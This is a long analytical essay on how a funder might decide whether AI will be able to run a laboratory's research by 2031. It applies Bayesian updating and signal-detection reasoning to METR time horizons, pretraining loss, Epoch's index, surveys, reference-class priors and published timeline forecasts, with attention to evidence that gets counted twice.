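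The funder can still use the analysts' proposed scorecard for smaller predictions. It might record a few dozen forecasts, such as the probability that an AI agent will complete a particular month-long software project by June 2028. By 2029 it would know whether its advisers tend to expect too much or too little. This would not give it a d′ for short timelines, because an adviser who predicts software projects well can still be bad at predicting when AI will run a laboratory. Similarly, tornado forecasters' results for weak storms are a poor guide to their results for strong ones, even though they use the same radar for both.

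A written record would also help the funder notice an overreaction. If the funder lowers its threshold from 17% to 5% after a surprising model release, its implied k rises from about 5 to 19. The release may be a good reason to raise the probability of short timelines, but the funder should be able to explain why the release also made a miss almost four times as bad relative to a false alarm.

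## How well current evidence separates short from long timelines

The funder cannot calculate a d′ for its timeline evidence because it has no resolved cases in which to count hits and false alarms. An experiment on small models shows what measuring one properly would require. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models until each one suddenly learned to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A particular change inside the network came first, typically 975 training steps earlier, and its timing predicted the timing of the new ability almost perfectly. To find the false-alarm rate, Howe also trained 10 models on text without repetition, from which they could never learn the ability, and the internal change appeared in none of them. Howe then switched to an artificial language in which the change was useful independently of the ability, and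 it appeared in all 10 models that could not learn the ability. Only a rule that also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour avoided false alarms in both languages.

The same indicator was excellent in one setting and useless in another. Howe found this by building cases where the capability could not arrive. Nobody can build a world with long timelines, so the funder has to rely on people's judgements of how probable the evidence is under short and long timelines, forecasters' records on settled questions, and simulations.

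### One update, counted once and twice

Suppose an adviser thinks a certain report of fast progress had a 60% chance of appearing if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the report doubles the odds of short timelines. The funder's prior rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 33% (odds of 1 to 2). If we treat 60% and 30% as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, the report has a d′ of about 0.8.

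A week later, a second report reaches the same conclusion from the same data. A funder that treats it as independent will double the odds again and reach 50%. It should instead ask how probable the second report was given the first. If anyone analysing those data would have written much the same report, the second one was equally probable under short and long timelines, and the funder should stay at 33%. If the second report adds a little evidence, with a probability of 90% under short timelines and 80% under long ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.125 and the funder should move to 36%. When k is 1.5, the threshold is 40%, so the funder would pivot only because it had counted the same evidence twice.

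This problem came up in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Within five days, a funder could have read three interpretations of this one assessment, all arguing that advanced AI may be close: *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

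Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake on a larger scale. They describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and say the signal is stronger because all three have shifted towards earlier dates. But survey respondents and traders watch the same capability trends, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

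### Asking forecasters how informative an indicator is

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the value of indicators before the outcome is known. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, about which events would most change their minds about the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions about such events. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if each event happened and if it didn't. On average, the questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

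That is a reason to ask experts what would change their minds before choosing indicators. The funder cannot get a d′ from the study, because it concerned extinction rather than arrival dates and measured how much eight people expected to change their views, which may differ from how much they should.

The funder can use the same method for timelines. Suppose an adviser gives short timelines a 20% chance, and would raise that to 30% if an AI agent finished a certain month-long software project by June 2028 and lower it to 10% if none did. These numbers are consistent only if the adviser gives the event a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's estimates then imply that the event has a 75% chance if timelines are short and a 44% chance if they are long, which is a d′ of about 0.8. If the adviser instead gives the event a 90% chance, the four numbers are inconsistent and the adviser should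 revise at least one.

### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time horizon, the best-known capability trend. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

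*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the exact horizons of the best models since then are uncertain.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none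 of the designs useful.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes and look like a burst of progress.

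METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but its size suggests that the horizon overstates how close AI is to doing a laboratory's work.

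The trend on checkable tasks is probably very likely even if timelines are long, since Newman's slow path also includes steady gains on self-contained coding problems. The weakness on tasks that need judgement is slightly more probable if timelines are long, but it is only weak evidence for long timelines, because models that will acquire judgement by 2030 might also lack it in 2026.

Greenblatt's post shows how to get more evidence out of the trend. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which he says might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but this didn't happen. If such a jump had a 25% chance under short timelines and 10% under long ones, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83, which lowers a 20% prior to 17%. The jump itself would have raised it to 38%. A rare and striking sign therefore shifts the estimate much more when it appears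 than when it doesn't.

### Simulating a late alarm

If a test lacks hard enough tasks, evaluators may not notice a dangerous level of capability until long after AI has reached it. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this problem for 2025 to 2030. In the simulation, time horizons double every seven months, and doubling the length of a task doubles the cost of running an AI on it. An ideal test includes tasks ranging from those the current AI solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

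Every three months, the simulated AI attempts the tasks, and the evaluators check whether it has passed a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 290 hours of human work. Bova compared two ways to check this. The logistic estimator fits a curve to the successes and failures, as METR does, and uses the curve to estimate the horizon. The weighted score adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight, which resembles the usual practice of reporting the share of tasks solved. The lag is the median extra time before the evaluators detect the crossing, counting only runs where they detect it.

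The logistic estimator showed no substantial lag, even with a much smaller budget. The weighted score worked well only when the budget was close to full. As the budget shrank, its alarm came late, and in a growing share of runs it never came, because an AI can't earn points on tasks that the evaluators have removed. In signal detection terms, cutting the budget unintentionally raises the criterion.

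Bova's result is a good reason to avoid simple scores, but it probably overstates the logistic estimator's accuracy. The simulated AI's successes follow a logistic curve by design, so fitting one to the easier tasks shows how it would do on the harder ones. Real models may depart from the curve at the difficulty levels where tasks are missing. METR uses this estimator and still considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Time horizons have also been doubling faster than every seven months, which gives evaluators less time to add harder tasks before they need them.

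### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures so that laboratories could use a shared measure in safety standards.

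*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also gives Anthropic's loss curve, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight models, capability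 at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's sample of unseen code was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

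The most useful challenge for the funder comes from gw (2026), who argues in the forum post *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. On this account, the sudden drop would have happened whether timelines were short or long.

The funder can update on the drop without deciding whether gw is right. Suppose that with a backlog, the drop had a 90% chance of happening whether timelines are short or long. Without one, it had a 50% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. If the funder were sure there was no backlog, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5, and its probability of short timelines would rise from 20% to 38%. If it gives the backlog a 50% chance, the drop's average probability is 70% if timelines are short and 55% if they are long. The ratio falls to about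 1.3, and the funder's probability of short timelines rises from 20% to only 24%.

The next few models should help separate these explanations, because a backlog eventually runs out. If loss is still falling at the new rate at the end of 2027, gw's account will be much harder to defend.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The index in Lorica's example comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can still track progress after models have mastered any single test. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

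In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The scale has no natural unit, so the meaning of a 10-point gain depends on the statistical model behind the index, and the gap in ability between 160 and 170 need not equal the gap between 130 and 140. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks it diverges from Epoch's because it includes more coding and independent work by AI agents, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. He gives Anthropic's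 more weight because coding skill is more likely to speed up AI research.

The index did not show the sudden break that appeared in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a better-pretrained model might gain less from thinking longer, and its score would rise by less than its loss suggests. Until someone tests this, the funder should be wary of treating the loss as a sign of general acceleration.

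A record score alone is weak evidence that AI will run a laboratory by 2031, because new records would be likely almost every year even if that didn't happen until 2035.

### AI doing AI research

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is closest to the funder's target. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. Cotra's summary says that, on the company's version of the index, Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

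Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers' labour to speed up roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Her estimate is higher because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

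The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR has criticised this kind of self-report. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. Other measures also have problems. Kwa (2026) infers that AI at least doubles a researcher's output because Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code each day as before. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. METR (2026) found in a controlled trial that recent models speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced ones down, but it is unsure whether the trial's method still works. METR also wrote in a July 2026 note that benchmarks of AI research often lack a good human comparison and use textbook problems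 unlike those at the frontier.

If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, it probably has a higher likelihood ratio than the other indicators. AI that already doubles the pace of progress is a step towards AI that does all the research, and Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. A world with long timelines could still produce the same estimate if the rest of the research proved much harder to automate, or if the gain were mostly a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

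The funder can't check which account is better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The funder therefore has to judge how often careful evaluators with this access would report a doubling if timelines were long. If they would do so 30% of the time, compared with 70% if timelines were short, the likelihood ratio would be 2.3, and the funder's probability of short timelines would rise from 20% to 37%. If the 30% were 50%, it would rise to 26%.

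### What the indicators add up to

The four kinds of indicator overlap. Epoch's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both measure success on tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's finding about Anthropic depends on a version of the index. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses the index to check whether METR's faster trend is real. But reasoning models could have raised both measures without bringing AI correspondingly closer to running a laboratory.

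The effect on sensitivity is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are n indicators, each with the same d′, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ within each state. The best combination of them has a sensitivity of

d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Four independent indicators with a d′ of 0.5 each would give a combined d′ of 1. If each pair had a correlation of 0.7, the combined d′ would be only 0.57. For the funder with a k of 5 and a prior of 20%, that correlation would raise the expected loss from 0.55 to about 0.68, compared with 0.80 for always pivoting. Nobody has measured the 0.5 or the 0.7, but under these assumptions a new independent indicator would help much more than another benchmark with the same correlation. The benchmark would add less than 0.01 to the combined d′, while the independent indicator would raise it to 0.76.

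### The dispute over AI 2027

Even a precise indicator doesn't give a date for a capability until someone decides what reading corresponds to it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt at this in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

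One of their methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until AI could do all of an AI researcher's coding. It started in 2025 with a 15-minute horizon and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave similar weight to two trends, one in which every doubling takes the same time and one in which each takes 10% less time than the last. They disagreed about the horizon AI would need, with choices ranging from a month and a half of human work to ten years. The table shows the time to arrival under each combination of trend and required horizon, before the model's other adjustments, such as for AI speeding up research.

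| Trend | 1.5 months of work needed | 10 years of work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |

The same data therefore allow dates from 2027 to 2031. Critics objected most to the accelerating trend. Its doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months however short it was at the start. When one reader ran the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The forecast's early dates therefore come mainly from the assumed curve rather than from the current abilities of AI.

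The horizon trend must steepen at some point if an AI that can do research of any length is coming, because such an AI would have no finite horizon. Todd notes that many people expect this steepening because the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months. But that argument leaves open when the steepening would start and how fast it would happen, and a handful of data points from 2024 and 2025 couldn't settle either question.

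The forecasters have since accepted much of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

Judgement still plays a large part in timeline forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

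Lifland and colleagues all forecast after METR's report on Anthropic that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. That capability is close to the one the funder is considering. The new forecast relies much less on the disputed curve, but it relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is based on evidence that outsiders cannot see. The critics were right that the 2025 data did not establish the scenario's dates, but this was not evidence that the dates were wrong.

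### Forecasters' track records

Forecasters have a track record only on questions nearer than the arrival of advanced AI. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all of them had been too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

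The Forecasting Research Institute found errors in the same direction when it scored a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems achieved the result in July 2025.

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours by February. But forecasts can also overestimate progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, though Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%.

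Whether such errors are evidence about timelines depends on how a forecaster arrived at a date. Lifland and Kokotajlo's dates depend directly on the pace of progress, so they could adjust them for the error. At 65% of the expected pace, the rapid takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A superforecaster who underestimated AI at mathematics may have put full automation of research decades away for a different reason, such as a belief that test scores don't predict performance on messy work. Fast progress on tests does not refute that belief, and the useless test designs that METR's staff received fit it quite well.

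Counting forecasting errors also overstates the evidence they provide when they share a cause, because ten such errors are closer to one independent observation than to ten. If forecasters in 2022 failed to foresee reasoning models, for example, that one oversight would have made their forecasts too low on mathematics, coding and science questions.

A funder that takes advice from these forecasters should find out whether they have already adjusted their estimates for past errors. Suppose an adviser put short timelines at 10%, saw how far off the earlier forecasts had been, and moved to 20%. If the funder then raises the 20% to 33% because forecasters have been too slow, it has corrected for the same errors twice.

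## Whether short timelines have a usable base rate

The funder's 20% prior has been an assumption so far. The company in McClelland's drug-testing example could find its base rate by counting the employees who use drugs. Advanced AI will arrive once or never, so the funder has nothing to count, and it isn't obvious what a base rate for short timelines would mean.

### Frequencies, reference classes and degrees of belief

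The drug-testing company's base rate is a frequency, the share of cases in which something is true. A reference-class estimate uses the frequency from similar cases. To estimate how soon AI researchers will reach their goal, we might look at how often other research fields reached theirs within a given number of years. But the arrival of advanced AI belongs to many classes, including technologies that a field set out to build, inventions that transform work, and events that people have wrongly predicted before. These classes have different frequencies, and counting more cases doesn't settle which class to use.

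A degree of belief is a person's confidence that something is true, and it shows in the bets they would accept. Someone who gives short timelines a 20% chance should regard odds of 4 to 1 against them as fair. Degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability, but they don't have to match any frequency.

To apply the threshold p*, a funder needs only a degree of belief, because expected cost is an average over the worlds the funder considers possible. Some people doubt that such probabilities mean anything. In the comments on an August 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, one reader asked where anyone could get a base distribution for an unprecedented event. Another comment dismissed a change from 25% to 23%, saying both amounted to two coin tosses.

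No data could show that 20% is correct and 30% is wrong, as the doubters say. But the funder's decision implies a judgment about the probability even if it refuses to name a number. If its k is 5 and it doesn't act, it is treating the chance of short timelines as below 17%.

### Davidson's reference classes

The most careful attempt at a reference-class estimate is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew when AI research began and that it had not yet produced AGI, but ignored how capable AI had become. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

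In the simplest version, each year since 1956 is a trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, the chance in the year after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success at some point in the next m years is then

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook formula for such cases, sets N to 2, which would have given the field a 50% chance of success in its first year. Davidson considered that far too high. He compared AI with classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, and settled on an N of about 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000.

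By the end of 2026 the field will have gone 71 years without achieving AGI. If N is 300, meaning the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2031 is 5/375, or 1.3%. It is 2.9% if N is 100, 0.5% if N is 1,000, and 6.5% under Laplace's rule. Davidson got higher figures when he counted trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

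The choice of reference class matters a great deal, and Davidson had to make it by judgement. His method has one advantage for the funder, which is that it leaves out capability trends, so the funder can then add them as evidence. The trends would need a combined likelihood ratio of 74 to raise the probability from 1.3% to 50%.

### Surveys of researchers and experts

Most people who want a prior use a survey instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports forecasts that 2,778 researchers made in late 2023. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.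 Their combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation as soon as they can do every task. Both survey groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so economic deployment is a poor explanation for the 69-year gap between the two milestones, though Sarma and colleagues say the occupation milestone also requires it. They also note that the framing of the question can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is held fixed.

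If we assume the chance accumulates evenly between the dates given, the first wording implies a probability of about 18% by the end of 2031 and the second about 6%. With a k of 5, the threshold is 17%, so a funder that took its probability from this survey would pivot under the first wording but not the second.

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

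The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' forecasts by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2058. These figures are approximate, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.

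The experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a system first meets the definition. Such questions are easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that it had mispresented another question of this kind, and the institute corrected the error.

### A forecasting platform and a model

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 4 September 2026, its median date for AGI was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August forecast. The reader doesn't say which definition of AGI the date uses. Metaculus has had a weak and a strong version, and some of its criteria involve robotics, which the LEAP definition leaves out.

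The AI Futures Project relies on a model, which it adjusts by judgement. A simplified version, which it explained in August, starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that they worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding around May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest credible value, it would take nearly nine doublings and the date would be almost two years later.

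The full model adds the effect of AI on the pace of AI research, among other things. The forecasters then adjust its output for whatever they think it omits. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and used 60% instead. A forecast like this is still a degree of belief, although the model makes it easier to see which assumptions the forecast depends on.

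It can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025, then 2028, and by August 2025 the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put automated coding three to five years later than the team's previous model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That August, Kokotajlo gave such AI a 23% chance of arriving before 2028. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave it between 35% and 65%.

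The November figures assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, so the funder has to account for a deliberate slowdown itself. If it accepts a 60% forecast but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the capability past its cutoff, its probability should be 45%.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should adopt broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that spreads over decades, rather than look for the one source that is right. He argues that informed people disagree widely and draw on evidence from different fields that no single person can judge well. Anyone with a narrow range of dates would have to be almost certain that they see things more clearly than equally competent people who disagree.

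Ord adds that the forecasters' own distributions are broad. When he wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker would reasonably conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen.

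The LEAP data support both of Ord's arguments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. A funder that adopted one expert's range would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks that governments hedge too little against an early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may neglect slow projects. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects advanced AI much sooner than Ord does, but he also rejects any plan that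 works only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

One reader agreed with Ord about how broad the distribution is but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, and gave the full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. This reader also argued that work aimed at short timelines has more influence, because fewer people are doing it and the danger is greater, and that it would still be fairly useful if timelines were long. These last arguments are about payoffs, so if they are right, they raise k whatever the prior is. Another reader disputed that the AI safety community is already hedging, arguing that much of its research on problems other than alignment would come too late if timelines were short.

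The vagueness of Ord's milestone also matters more for a prior than he allows. His examples range from AI that could take over from humanity to AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, so some of the width of his distribution may reflect uncertainty about what he is forecasting. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can plan for from the valley even though it has no sharp edge. But he also says the idea is less useful close up, and that it is already getting misty. A funder with a cutoff in 2031 is close enough to need a more precisely defined milestone.

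Ord makes a good case against planning around a single year, but broad distributions can still differ greatly in how much probability falls before the funder's cutoff. Ord gives his milestone about a 20% chance within five years. Kokotajlo's distribution was also broad, but he gave his milestone a 63% chance before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033.

### Counting the trends twice

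A forecast made today already includes the trends the forecaster knows about. For example, METR's report might move a forecaster from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A funder that adopts the 50% and then updates on the report by the same ratio will reach 70%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

Double counting is a real risk, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single source of their November change. In the April forecast, Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to less formal evidence, the repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was close. A funder that started from the April forecast and raised it because laboratory staff seemed worried would have counted the staff's opinions twice.

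A forecast may already account for events that happen after it is made. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast, one of the forecasters said it had not. Lifland and colleagues already expected a more powerful model every few months. So the funder should ask how surprising the news is, given the forecast. The acceleration at Anthropic was surprising by this test. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

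Mowshowitz thinks many people should have made the same change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If so, the report was strong evidence for people who had ignored those statements but weaker evidence for people who had believed them, so no single likelihood ratio applies to every reader.

Averaging several forecasters can cause the same problem. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, so an average of all three would count those views more than once. He also chose the inputs for all three versions of the model, which used time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue. He was struck that they gave similar dates, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

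A funder that trusts a current forecast for its own milestone and date doesn't need a separate prior, a likelihood ratio or β*. The forecast is already P, the probability after the evidence, so the funder can compare it directly with p*. With a forecast of 30%, it should pivot if k is 5 but not if k is 1. It needs Bayes' rule only for evidence the forecaster did not have, such as a later report or private information from a laboratory.

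### The sources as odds

To compare the sources, the table uses a single milestone, AI that can do practically all cognitive work at least as well as a good professional, and a single date, the end of 2031. The questions behind most of the sources were slightly different, and we again assume that the chance accumulates evenly between the dates given. For the AI Futures Project, the table uses the chance before 2028, which understates the chance by 2031.

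| Source | Its own milestone and date | Chance by the end of 2031 | Odds on short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's formula, N = 300 | Virtually any cognitive task at human cost, 2027–2031 | 1.3% | 1 to 74 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work: 20% by 2039 | 8% | 1 to 11.5 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, including physical ones: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 18% | 1 to 4.6 |
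| Metaculus | AGI: 50% by February 2033 | 41% | 1 to 1.4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks: 35–65% before 2028, with no slowdown | At least 35–65% | From 1 to 1.9, up to 1.9 to 1 |

The highest odds among the forecasts are about 21 times the lowest. Davidson's figure leaves out the trends, so it is not a forecast in the same sense, but including it would raise the ratio to nearly 140. A 25% chance of a slowdown lasting past 2031 would cut the highest forecast from 65% to 49% and the ratio from 21 to 11. The capability that matters to the funder, AI that can do all of a laboratory's research, is narrower than AI that can do practically all cognitive work, so the chance of reaching it is probably somewhat higher in each row.

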